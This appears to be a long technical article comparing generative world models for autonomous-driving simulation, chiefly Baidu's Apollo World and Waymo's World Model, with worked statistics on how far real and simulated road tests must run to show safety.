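The final grid has 96 by 96 cells with four numbers each, or 36,864 numbers in total, compared with about 4.3 million in a single colour image of 1600 by 900 pixels. The grid covers an area 160 metres across, so each cell is about 1.7 metres wide, and its four numbers have to represent everything from the road surface to the top of a lorry.

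### Predicting the future with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. In training, researchers add random noise to real examples, and the network learns to predict that noise. BEVWorld's training minimises the difference

loss = |predicted noise − added noise|

To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it at each step until the result is plausible. Because the starting noise is random, the model can generate several futures for the same street.

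BEVWorld denoises its grids rather than images, which takes much less computation. It receives the grids for the present moment and two earlier ones, six grids of pure noise for the future, and the car's movement and steering over the whole period. About 50 denoising steps turn the six noise grids into predictions at half-second intervals.

### Turning the grid back into images and lidar data

A flat grid contains no explicit heights, so another network first expands it into a three-dimensional block of small cells. BEVWorld then sends an imaginary ray through this block for every lidar beam and for every point of a coarse image, and samples 150 places along each ray. The network estimates the opacity α of each place, from 0 for empty air to 1 for a solid surface. The weight of place i is

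w[i] = α[i] × (1 − α[1]) × … × (1 − α[i−1])

so anything behind a solid surface counts for nothing. For the camera, BEVWorld adds up the features along the ray using these weights, and a final network turns the result into a full-size colour image. For lidar, it adds up the distances t[i] in the same way:

D = sum of w[i] × t[i]

Suppose a ray passes through points 10, 20 and 30 metres away, with opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18, so the lidar distance, a weighted average, is 20.8 metres. This is close to the most likely surface, at 20 metres, but an average can also fall in the empty space between a van and the wall behind it.

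Both sensors use the same block, so they tend to show the van in the same place. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rays with a general-purpose network that had to learn the geometry itself, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the images rose from 5.5 to 67.3. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Because it measures whether the images look real as a group, a convincing picture with a car in the wrong lane can still score well.

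### How accurate BEVWorld was

The researchers used 3 million frames from CARLA, a game-like simulator, and nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The nuScenes training set has 700 drives of 20 seconds each, less than four hours in total.

For lidar, they measured the Chamfer distance, which matches each generated point with the nearest real one and vice versa, and averages the gaps. The results on nuScenes were:

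| Model | Lidar error after 1 second | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SPFNet | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| S2Net | 1.70 | 2.06 |
| 4D-Occ | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Copilot4D without guidance | not given | 1.40 |
| BEVWorld | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Copilot4D with guidance | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Guidance strengthens the input's influence on the prediction but roughly doubles the computation. With guidance, Copilot4D was more accurate than BEVWorld, but it also used six past frames instead of three, and it generates only lidar data.

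BEVWorld's videos had an FID of 19.0, slightly better than the 20.3 of Drive-WM, another multi-camera model. When Drive-WM also received hand-labelled information about the scene, its FID fell to 15.8. BEVWorld needed no such labels, so it could learn from large numbers of ordinary recordings.

BEVWorld's images still got worse quickly, with FID rising from 22.9 after one second to 37.4 after three. Zhang and colleagues noted that moving objects were sometimes blurred, which is a serious fault in a driving simulator because a car has to avoid those objects. They also described the 50 denoising steps as slow and computationally demanding.

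### All at once or step by step

BEVWorld generates all six future frames in a single run, a design Zhang and colleagues chose to avoid the errors that accumulate in step-by-step generation. A mask in the network stops earlier frames from using information from later ones, so BEVWorld arguably meets the causality requirement Baidu later set.

BEVWorld has more trouble with interactivity because it needs the car's actions for all three seconds before it starts generating. If a pedestrian steps into the road in the first generated frame and the driving software brakes, the other five frames still show the car following its original plan. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about 42 metres in those three seconds.

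Engineers could keep only the first frame, give BEVWorld the new action and run it again, but then it would also be generating step by step, and its errors would accumulate. They can choose how much to generate at a time. A 30-minute trip consists of 600 blocks of three seconds or 18,000 blocks of a tenth of a second. Longer blocks give errors fewer chances to pass from one block to the next, but the car's actions take longer to have any effect.

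*DriVerse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later Baidu paper, measured how much joining blocks together reduces accuracy. Two of the researchers had worked on BEVWorld. Their model turns one front-camera image and a planned path into a video. It generates eight seconds in one go and makes longer videos by continuing from its own frames. The researchers reconstructed the camera's path from each video and compared it with the requested path.

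| Length of video | Video error (FVD) | Deviation from requested path |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, one block | 204 | 1.68 m |
| 15 seconds | 265 | 2.10 m |
| 30 seconds | 281 | 2.74 m |

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) extends FID to whole clips. It rose most between 8 and 15 seconds, when the model began to continue from its own output. Some of the growing deviation would probably occur anyway, because a longer drive leaves more room for error.

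Sharp turns were much harder because most of the original view soon disappears. In 15-second videos with turns of more than 40 degrees, the deviation was 4.65 metres, even though DriVerse starts a new block early when too little of the first frame remains visible. Without this, the deviation was 7.54 metres. DriVerse produced no lidar data, and the researchers had not yet connected it to driving software.

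### How Apollo World handles the trade-off

Although Apollo World generates step by step, Baidu's team begins by training a model that generates whole clips at once, as BEVWorld does. The team then retrains this model to use only present and past frames. In the last stage, the new model continues from its own generated frames, and the original model helps to correct the complete clip. This trains the new model to recover from its own errors. The new model also needs four denoising steps instead of 35.

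The team compared the two versions on ten-second clips from 200 scenes that it had kept out of training. Lower values are better.

| Measure | Whole clip at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| FVD, standard cameras | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| FVD, fisheye cameras | 48.7 | 43.4 |
| Lidar error (Chamfer distance) | 0.275 m | 0.333 m |

Step-by-step generation made the lidar points about 21% less accurate and had mixed effects on the video. This is a modest drawback given the ability to react, at least over ten seconds. The report has no equivalent figures for a complete taxi trip.

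These errors are not comparable with BEVWorld's, because Apollo World's generator has an easier task. A separate traffic model first determines where every road user goes, and the generator receives a drawing of the road with a box for each road user. BEVWorld has to predict the traffic and the sensor data together. The drawing also limits drift. Because the traffic model tracks a parked van's position, the van can stay in place even if its colour or shape changes slightly in the images.

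Apollo World does not use a shared bird's-eye grid for its sensor data either. It keeps the data from its ten cameras and four lidars in their original formats, and sensors with overlapping views exchange information inside the network. This avoids reducing the scene to coarse cells, but the network has to learn much of the agreement between sensors that BEVWorld gets from the geometry of its rays. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey, describes OmniGen, a later model from other researchers that also produces images and lidar data from a shared bird's-eye grid.

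Apollo World is closer to AADS than to BEVWorld in that it simulates the traffic first and then renders it. It can place simulated vehicles in three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets and use these scenes to guide the images it generates. Unlike AADS, it can change the weather in response to a written instruction.

### Simulated road users that avoid collisions

The traffic models differ more. AADS chooses each road user's velocity from recorded ones, according to penalties the researchers defined. In Apollo World, one network predicts all road users' next moves together, and each road user has its own destination. This network learned from about 1.2 billion frames, which may be the "more than one billion" that Baidu mentioned in Shenzhen. The sensor generator learned from far less data, 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, or about 460 hours.

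The World Model Team tested the traffic with the software that drives Apollo Go's cars. In ordinary scenes, 92.3% of runs ended without a collision when other road users followed their recorded paths, and 98.9% when they could react. In a set of dangerous scenes where every replay ended in a collision, road users that could react avoided it 93.7% of the time. This confirms that log replay produces many false crashes, but not that real drivers would have prevented as many.

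There is some reason to suspect they would not. The team penalised collisions in the last stage of training, which cut the simulated road users' collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%. But their average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres, so they behaved slightly less like the people in the recordings. In normal use, a backup planner also steps in when a predicted move would cause a collision. Both measures could make the AI Driver look safer than it is.

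Engineers can make the simulated road users more aggressive. In busy scenes, 2.1% of these road users' runs ended in a collision with the tested car at the most cautious setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. The setting can therefore change the collision rate sevenfold, and the report does not say which one matches the drivers of a particular city. The team lists a reliable way of evaluating driving software as future work. Such a method would have to distinguish the AI Driver's errors from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated road users.

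## The Waymo World Model, the closest comparable system

Nine months before the Shenzhen event, Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, announced a simulator that does much the same job as Apollo World. Waymo's cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) autonomously. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 February 2026 and reports that Waymo expects the simulator to help it enter more markets.

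Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model as the part of its simulation system that generates the surroundings, including camera and lidar data, for its driving software, the Waymo Driver. The company adapted the model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

### What Genie 3 does

Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through. It generates each frame from the description, the previous frames and the user's latest action (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). It produces 24 frames per second at 720p, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to generate each one. While the scene is running, the user can type in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character arriving.

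AADS worked from laser scans of a street, but Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. A tree that leaves the picture looks the same when it returns because the network refers back to earlier frames, up to about a minute old. The scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes. A taxi averaging 25 kilometres an hour covers about 420 metres in a minute, so if it drove around a block longer than that, the parked cars at the starting point might look different when it returned.

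DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an AI agent that carries out tasks in virtual worlds. The researchers gave SIMA a goal, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which was not given the goal. A driving test also needs to withhold the robotaxi's destination from the world model, since other road users don't know it in real traffic.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several limitations of Genie 3 that would matter for driving. It could not reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, and accurately modeling interactions between several independent agents was still a research problem. Legible text often appeared only when the user had included it in the description, so a speed-limit sign might be unreadable. Waymo has not said how far its adaptation overcomes each of these limitations.

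### From video to lidar

Waymo adapted Genie 3 through post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general dataset. According to Waymo, this lets the model use what Genie 3 learned from two-dimensional video to generate lidar data that matches the sensors on Waymo's cars. Waymo has not published the network's design or how much driving data it used.

The transfer is difficult because video contains no distances. An object of height H at distance Z appears in a camera image with a height of

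h = f × H / Z

where f is again the focal length in pixels. An elephant three metres tall and 30 metres away therefore looks as tall as a 1.5-metre calf 15 metres away, but the lidar points have to be at 30 metres in one case and 15 in the other. The model has to work out the distance from other clues, such as the animal's proportions and where its feet touch the road. Waymo's fleet records camera images together with lidar, so its data can teach this relation for cars and pedestrians. The model then has to extend it to animals that the fleet has never scanned.

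Waymo shows a generated point cloud of an elephant that viewers can rotate, but has not compared it with a scan of a real one. A more practical check would be to remove all recordings of one kind of object, such as horses, from the training data, then compare generated horses with the real scans in those recordings.

*HelloWorld* (2026), by other researchers, describes a similar driving world model. It has two billion parameters, builds on a general video model, and adds a separate branch for lidar. The model shares information between its seven camera views so that they show the same scene. This design makes Waymo's approach plausible, though Waymo may have solved the problem differently.

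The Waymo Driver also uses radar, which tracks speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure the cameras, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The February announcement mentions only camera and lidar output. To test the complete Driver, Waymo would need radar data from another simulator, especially for the kind of extreme weather the announcement features.

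The model can also convert ordinary video from a phone or dashcam into a simulation of what the Waymo Driver's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Engineers could use such simulations to preview a street before sending a car. The camera view comes from real footage, but the model has to infer the lidar data and everything outside the frame.

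### Three means of control

The first control is the car's driving actions. Engineers can take a recorded drive in which the Waymo Driver gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had driven on more confidently. Waymo compares this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs fitted to recorded images. Such reconstructions break down when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never saw some of what should now be visible. The Waymo World Model generates the missing parts, which keeps the picture realistic but not necessarily accurate. For example, it may put a van in an empty side street that the car's cameras never recorded.

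The second control, scene layout, covers the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. For example, engineers could add a car to the neighbouring lane of a recorded scene and have it pull in front of the Waymo Driver.

Engineers can use text prompts to change the time of day or the weather, or to create an entire scene. Text is the most flexible control, but presumably the least exact. The prompt "a car cuts in", for example, doesn't specify the distance or speed, which determine whether the manoeuvre is dangerous. Engineers who want to repeat a test precisely would therefore use the layout control.

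### Tornadoes, floods and elephants

Most of the scenes in the announcement show events a fleet would almost never record. The Waymo Driver meets a tornado, drives out of a fire, and enters a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. It also encounters an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a car-sized tumbleweed. Less exotic scenes include a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a car with badly secured furniture on its roof.

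These scenes can test whether the Driver detects a problem and responds sensibly. In the flooded street, it should stop or turn round, and the images only have to be realistic enough for it to recognise deep water. If it drove in, the test would be much harder to trust, because the simulator would have to predict when the tyres lose their grip and the car starts to float, and ordinary videos of floods rarely show how deep the water is.

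The elephant raises a similar problem, because general video shows how elephants look and walk but contains few examples of one responding to a braking car. A test can show that the Waymo Driver slows down for a large animal in its lane, but it is weak evidence about whether creeping forward would make the animal move away or charge.

### Waymo's simulated road users

Engineers can use the layout control to specify what other road users do, but the February announcement does not explain what determines their behavior when engineers specify nothing. Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests an answer. It describes a simulator that keeps a compact list of the objects in the scene and generates camera and lidar data from it. This resembles Apollo World, where a traffic model moves the road users and a second model draws them.

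*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic model of this kind, developed mainly at Waymo. The model is meant to simulate a whole trip across a city, and its proposed uses include checking the quality of pick-ups and drop-offs. Sakshum Kulshrestha and Yijing Bai, who co-wrote the paper, later contributed to the Waymo World Model, but Waymo has not said whether the two systems work together.

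SceneDiffuser++ is a diffusion model, like BEVWorld, but it generates tables of numbers instead of sensor data. For every road user and time step, the table contains a position, direction, size and type. A second table holds the positions and colours of the traffic lights. On a long trip the tested car leaves the original traffic behind, so the model also has to add new road users and remove old ones. It does this with an extra number v for each road user, which indicates whether that road user is present. At every denoising step, the model replaces the road user's other values x with

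x ← v × x

so a road user that is probably absent fades towards zero. When the researchers used a sharp cut-off at v = 0.5 instead, the number of road users became much less realistic.

The new tests also change how the tested car and the traffic interact. An earlier version, SceneDiffuser, controlled both with a single model, which could let them avoid each other through coordination that real drivers do not have. The new tests use separate models for the car and the traffic, and each model receives the other's moves only after they have happened.

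The team trained SceneDiffuser++ on 9.1-second recordings and ran it for 60 seconds. They compared its simulated traffic with real traffic using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The table shows the results when a simple rule-based planner drove the tested car.

| What the researchers compared | Rule-based traffic | SceneDiffuser | SceneDiffuser++ |
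|---|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Road users entering the scene | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Average speed | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Collision rate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SceneDiffuser++ was clearly better at keeping the streets populated, but its collision rate was the least realistic of the three, which is a serious weakness in a safety test. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the traffic model planning four seconds at a time and sometimes placing a new car in the tested car's path. At 50 kilometres an hour, the tested car covers about 56 metres in four seconds. In a further test, with SceneDiffuser++ also driving the tested car, planning every second instead of every four reduced the divergence in collisions from 0.42 to 0.31, but it made the number of road users less realistic because the model had less time to plan where new ones should appear.

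The longest runs lasted 300 seconds. Between 30 and 300 seconds, the divergence in the number of road users rose from 0.25 to 0.40, while the figure for collisions hardly changed. Errors therefore accumulated in this model too, although it did not have to keep images consistent.

### Speed, length and use in testing

Waymo says a more efficient version of its world model runs in real time. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to generated camera and lidar data while the Waymo Driver evades the car. The efficient version also simulates longer scenes, such as passing a stopped vehicle on a motorway or driving through a busy neighbourhood. Waymo plays these videos at four times normal speed and gives no frame rate, maximum length or error figures.

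According to the 2025 article, Waymo makes such efficient versions by training a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" to imitate it, because the teacher needs too much computing for large-scale simulation. The student should keep most of the teacher's quality, but it could lose accuracy in rare situations without much effect on its average score. Waymo has not published a comparison of the teacher and student.

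Waymo uses simulation to train the Driver by reinforcement learning and to test changes before installing them in its cars. Another AI system, the Critic, looks for poor driving in simulation and on the road. The Driver, the simulator and the Critic all build on Waymo's Foundation Model, so they may share mistakes. If that model underestimates how far cyclists swerve, the simulated cyclists may ride too straight, the Driver may pass too close, and the Critic may not flag the error. Baidu faces a similar problem when it trains and tests its AI Driver in the same simulator.

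As a further safeguard, a separate onboard system checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. In his August 2026 article on the ten lessons, he calls log replay insufficient and says that traffic in Waymo's closed-loop simulation reacts to the Driver. He also insists that simulation cannot replace driving without a human in the car, because simulations may smooth over situations that occur on real roads.

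DeepMind has since released Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported in late October that it adds sound and more realistic physics. Genie 4 would not automatically make a better driving simulator. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around one minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, and still lists interaction between several agents and the accuracy of real places as open problems.

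### Comparison with Apollo World

| | Apollo World | Waymo World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training figures cover driving data | Genie 3, with post-training for driving |
| Sensors | Ten cameras and four lidars | Cameras and lidar, numbers not given |
| Other road users | A traffic model with adjustable driving styles | Engineers can set their behaviour; Waymo has also developed a separate traffic model |
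| Longest task shown | A complete taxi trip | Single scenes, some of them longer but of unstated length |
| Published evidence | Collision rates, plus video and lidar errors over ten seconds | Demonstration videos; traffic measurements only for SceneDiffuser++ |

Baidu has published more about its generated sensor data than Waymo has. Waymo does not appear to have released a technical paper on its world model. *BirdDreams*, a November 2026 paper on another driving world model, cites Waymo's February announcement instead.

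Chinese commentators see a difference in purpose. *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (魏, 2026) describes Waymo as still simulating elephants, while Baidu has already completed a whole taxi order in its virtual city. The article says Apollo World puts more emphasis on road users that react, camera and lidar data that match, and complete trips. This fairly describes what the two companies chose to show, except that Waymo's announcement also features both camera and lidar data.

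The comparison is misleading about what Waymo can simulate. Tan and colleagues published their model of reactive traffic 17 months before the Shenzhen event, and their stated goal was to simulate whole trips. Another Chinese comparison, 车东西's *得世界模型者得天下？* (2026), acknowledges that Waymo's engineers can also control how other road users behave.

Baidu has a stronger claim to simulating complete trips. SceneDiffuser++ ran for at most five minutes and produced no camera or lidar data. Baidu showed trips between named places with sensor data, including one to the A8 Music Building in Shenzhen and several from a hotel near Hong Kong's airport. Waymo has not publicly shown an equivalent. However, Baidu's demonstrations show only that Apollo World can run for that long, not how accurate it still is at the end.

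### General video or fleet data

Waymo argues for starting with general video because a fleet has limited experience. A model trained only on the fleet's recordings has little basis for generating a flood if no car has driven near one, while general video contains many kinds of floods, fires and animals. *HelloWorld* also argues that driving data alone limits the range of scenes, but adds that general video lacks the controls a simulator needs, such as exact positions for the other cars.

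However, *MAD* (2026), a paper on adapting video models to driving, reports that general models produce realistic images but struggle with physics, cause and effect, and scenes with several moving objects. They tend to repeat common patterns of motion even when the surroundings have changed. In a simulated driving test, for example, cars might keep driving along a lane that a lorry has just blocked.

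Fleet data includes the steering and braking commands for every moment, which ordinary video lacks, so a model can learn what followed from each action. It also shows events about as often as the fleet encounters them, unless engineers select only the dramatic recordings. People who upload videos prefer unusual events, so a model trained on their videos might predict too many crashes.

How much each advantage matters depends on what causes accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a car cuts in front of a robotaxi every 100 kilometres and the software fails in one case out of 10,000, which makes one failure per million kilometres. A large animal might appear on the road once every 100 million kilometres, so even if the software failed half the time, there would be only one failure per 200 million. Simulating cut-ins accurately would then matter 200 times as much as simulating large animals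 accurately. But if there were 1,000 different kinds of equally rare and difficult events, together they would cause five failures per million kilometres, five times as many as the cut-ins. Nobody can list all of these events in advance, which is the best reason to want a model with broad knowledge.

Developers can combine the two sources, as Waymo does with post-training. *MAD* reports that adapting a general video model to driving took about 25,000 GPU-hours for VISTA and 50,000 for GEM, two earlier research models. That is roughly 10 and 21 days on 100 GPUs. Apollo World may also use some general knowledge. Apollo Go is unlikely to have recorded roads under the northern lights, so Baidu's model probably learned what the lights look like from other material.

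A simulator can also combine two models, using a traffic model trained on fleet data to move the cars and a general video model to generate their appearance. This works well for a snowstorm, where the road users are familiar and mainly the scene looks different, although people also drive differently in snow. It helps less with the elephant, because a traffic model trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no examples of how an elephant moves. Either an engineer has to set the animal's path or the video model has to generate it.

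Waymo could measure how general video affects the model's simulation of ordinary traffic by training a second model on fleet data alone and comparing both with recordings of the same junctions. The company has not published such a test, so its videos of rare scenes remain the main public evidence for using general video.

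## Baidu's 700,000-kilometre road test and what virtual driving could replace

Before a new version of the AI Driver carries passengers, Baidu tests it on public roads with a safety driver on board. Yang Ze said that each version needs an average of over 700,000 kilometres of these tests, and that Baidu releases it only if no dangerous situation occurs during them. Gasgoo, which quotes him, adds that every new city or larger service area requires another round of validation.

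According to Lucia, Baidu wants Apollo World to reduce this costly testing. How much it can depends on what driving 700,000 kilometres without a dangerous situation proves, and whether virtual driving can prove the same.

Baidu does not appear to have published a definition of a dangerous situation. Some near misses are entirely another driver's fault, so the term presumably covers only situations that the software caused or handled badly. The definition matters because a test that counts every hard brake is much stricter than one that counts only narrowly avoided crashes.

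### Three years of testing in a day

Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, roughly what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years. Reuters attributes this comparison to Baidu, while 东方财富网 attributes it to industry analysts. Both may be right, since 魏 describes it as an industry estimate that Baidu cited.

Three years is 1,095 days, so the comparison holds only if a test car covers about 91 kilometres a day. At an average of 25 kilometres an hour, that takes less than four hours. At the same speed, a car that drove for 16 hours a day would cover 400 kilometres, so a day in Apollo World would equal about eight months of testing.

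At 91 kilometres a day, one car would need 21 years to drive 700,000 kilometres, and 100 cars would need 77 days. Apollo World covers as much distance per day as about 1,100 such cars, so it would need a week.

Apollo Go's passenger fleet covered 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, or about 370,000 a day, nearly four times Apollo World's daily maximum. But the fleet runs software that has already passed its road test, whereas Apollo World can test unreleased versions.

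### What a clean road test proves

If a version of the software gets into a dangerous situation once every r kilometres on average, and these situations occur at random, the chance that it drives n kilometres without one is approximately

P(no dangerous situation) = e^(−n/r)

For a test of 700,000 kilometres, this gives:

| Average distance between dangerous situations | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
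| 100,000 km | 0.1% |
| 233,000 km | 5% |
| 700,000 km | 37% |
| 7 million km | 90% |

The test reliably stops bad versions, but a mediocre one has a fair chance of passing. Statisticians interpret a pass by finding the rate of dangerous situations at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. If one occurs every r kilometres on average, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−n/r), which equals 0.05 when n/r is about 3. This gives the rule of three, which says that if nothing happens in n kilometres, the rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 700,000 kilometres, the limit is about one dangerous situation per 233,000 kilometres.

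At that limit, a driverless fleet covering 370,000 kilometres a day would get into about 1.6 dangerous situations a day. A version that passes probably has a lower true rate, but the road test alone cannot show this.

The rule also applies to a single test. If Baidu tested 20 versions that each got into a dangerous situation every 233,000 kilometres, about one of them would pass by luck.

### How far a car must drive to show a low death rate

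Deaths are so rare that much longer tests are necessary. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated the distances for three kinds of events, using the rates of human drivers in the United States in 2013. Converted to kilometres, their results at 95% confidence are:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
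| Human rate per 100 million km | 0.68 | 48 | 118 |
| Distance without any event to show a rate no higher than this | 443 million km | 6.3 million km | 2.6 million km |
| Distance to measure this rate to within 20% | 14 billion km | 201 million km | 82 million km |
| Distance to show a rate 20% lower | 18 billion km | 259 million km | 105 million km |

The distances in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They are much longer than the distances for a test with no events, because the cars have to drive until enough events have occurred to compare two similar rates.

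Baidu's 700,000-kilometre test would be too short even to show a crash rate as low as that of American drivers. But dangerous situations are presumably much more common than crashes, which makes the test more informative. If one in 100 led to a crash, the limit of one dangerous situation per 233,000 kilometres would imply at most one crash per 23 million kilometres. Baidu would have to know this ratio for the version it is testing, because new software can change it.

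Apollo Go says on its website that its cars have travelled over 330 million kilometres without a major accident. If "major" includes every death, the rule of three puts the death rate at no more than 0.91 per 100 million kilometres, about a third above the American rate. Even this record is therefore slightly too short to show that the cars match human drivers on deaths, and it combines many versions of the software.

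Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would cover about 97,000 kilometres a day, almost exactly Apollo World's claimed maximum. The shortest of the death-rate tests would take this fleet 12.5 years, and the longest about 500. Even if a virtual kilometre counted as much as a real one, the software would be long out of date before Apollo World could establish a death rate through ordinary driving.

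### Why virtual kilometres do not simply add up

A virtual kilometre is less useful than a real one if events are more or less frequent in the simulator than on the road. For example, the software might get into a dangerous situation every 200,000 kilometres on real roads but only every 2 million in Apollo World, because the simulated drivers brake too readily. Engineers would then expect 3.5 dangerous situations in 700,000 real kilometres and another 3.5 in 7 million virtual ones. The combined rate would be seven in 7.7 million kilometres, or one per 1.1 million, which would make the software look more than five times as safe as it is.

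More virtual driving would make this worse. With 77 million virtual kilometres, the combined figure would be one per 1.85 million kilometres. The margin of error would shrink, but the estimate would move towards the simulator's rate instead of the real one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sim2Val*, a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, that treating simulated results as equivalent to real ones can produce misleading estimates.

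### Pairing simulated drives with real ones

Luo and colleagues use simulation differently, with a statistical technique called control variates. Engineers run a simulated copy of each real test drive, then many additional simulated drives of the same general mix. They score every drive on a graded measure, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and calculate

estimate = F − β × (G_paired − G_extra)

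F is the average score on the road, G_paired is the average in the simulated copies, and G_extra is the average in the additional drives. The factor β reflects how strongly the real score changes with the simulated one.

Suppose the test cars kept an average of 2.0 metres from other vehicles on the road, 2.4 metres in the simulated copies of those drives, and 2.2 metres in the additional simulated drives. The real drives were apparently a little easier than usual. With β = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 2.0 − 0.9 × (2.4 − 2.2) = 1.82 metres. The simulator overstated the distance by 0.4 metres, but this error cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

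The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated scores, which is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if each predicts the other perfectly. With n paired drives and k additional simulated ones, the best achievable variance of the estimate is

variance = (Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

With unlimited simulation, the last factor falls to 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.36, so if all drives are equally long, Baidu would need 252,000 real kilometres instead of 700,000. At ρ = 0.3 it is 0.91, and Baidu would still need 637,000. The table also shows how many real kilometres Baidu would need when simulation is limited. At its claimed maximum rate, Apollo World could simulate an additional 700,000 kilometres in one week.

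| Correlation ρ | One week of simulation | Ten weeks | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 668,000 km | 642,000 km | 637,000 km |
| 0.8 | 420,000 km | 269,000 km | 252,000 km |
| 0.95 | 219,000 km | 75,000 km | 68,000 km |

A poor simulator saves little however long it runs. With a good one, ten weeks bring most of the possible saving.

Luo and colleagues tested the method with real cars at intersections, measuring the closest distance to another vehicle. Combining 138 pairs of real and simulated drives with 781 additional simulated drives gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, but the conditions were favourable, because the simulator reconstructed the recorded drives and the same software drove the real and simulated cars. They also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07 and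 the variance fell by just 0.3%. They then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because training used 50 of the 200 pairs.

To use this method, Baidu could start Apollo World from the same street and traffic as a real test drive and let the same version of the AI Driver continue. After a few junctions, the simulated traffic would probably differ a lot from the real traffic, which would lower the correlation. Short scenes would therefore be easier to pair than whole taxi trips. Luo and colleagues also allow looser pairs, such as a real night drive in a city and the average simulated result for that category.

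### Why the method does not work for a count of zero

Baidu's road test counts dangerous situations, and a version passes only if there are none. When a version passes, every real drive has a score of zero, so the real scores don't vary with the simulated ones. The estimated β is then zero, which removes the correction, and the formula gives a rate of zero. The upper limit from the rule of three is still one dangerous situation per 233,000 kilometres, whatever happened in the simulator.

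If Baidu kept testing after a dangerous situation, it could in principle estimate the correlation. For rare events, this is approximately

ρ = b / √(p × q)

where p is the share of real drives with a dangerous situation, q is the share of simulated drives with one, and b is the share of pairs in which both have one. If p and q are equal and half of the real dangerous situations also occur in the simulated copies, ρ is 0.5 and the variance falls by at most 25%. But to find out that half of them match, Baidu would need to see perhaps 50 on the road. At one per 200,000 kilometres, that would take 10 million kilometres.

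Engineers can instead measure something more common, such as how often the car comes within one second of a collision. This makes the statistics easier, but the result may be a poor guide to crash risk. For example, if they measure average distance from other vehicles, a version that keeps 2.1 metres away but hits one once in every 10,000 drives scores better than a version that keeps 2.0 metres away and never hits anything. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name measures of rare, severe outcomes as future work.

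### Choosing the dangerous scenes

Most kilometres, real or virtual, contain nothing that would distinguish a good version from a mediocre one. A simulated kilometre becomes much more informative if it contains a situation that could go wrong. As in the earlier example of cut-ins, engineers then have to weight the results by how often such scenes occur on real roads. With several types of scene, they add up the weighted results:

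failures per km = sum over scene types i of f[i] × p[i]

In this formula, f[i] is how often scene i occurs per real kilometre, and p[i] is the share of simulated runs of that scene in which the software fails. The example below uses invented figures, with 10,000 runs of each scene.

| Scene | Occurs once every | Failures in 10,000 runs | Resulting real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 1,000 km | 10 | 1 per million km |
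| A child runs into the road | 100,000 km | 100 | 1 per 10 million km |
| A traffic cone slides into the lane | 1 million km | 1,000 | 1 per 10 million km |

Together these add up to 1.2 failures per million kilometres, or one every 833,000 kilometres. The close cut-ins account for more than 80% of the failures on real roads, and the cone for only about 8%. Without the reweighting, the cone would look like the main problem, because it causes 90% of the simulated failures.

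If each scene is 200 metres long, the 30,000 runs add up to 6,000 kilometres, which Apollo World could simulate in about an hour and a half. A real fleet would need to drive 10 million kilometres to encounter 10,000 close cut-ins, and 10 billion kilometres to encounter 10,000 sliding cones.

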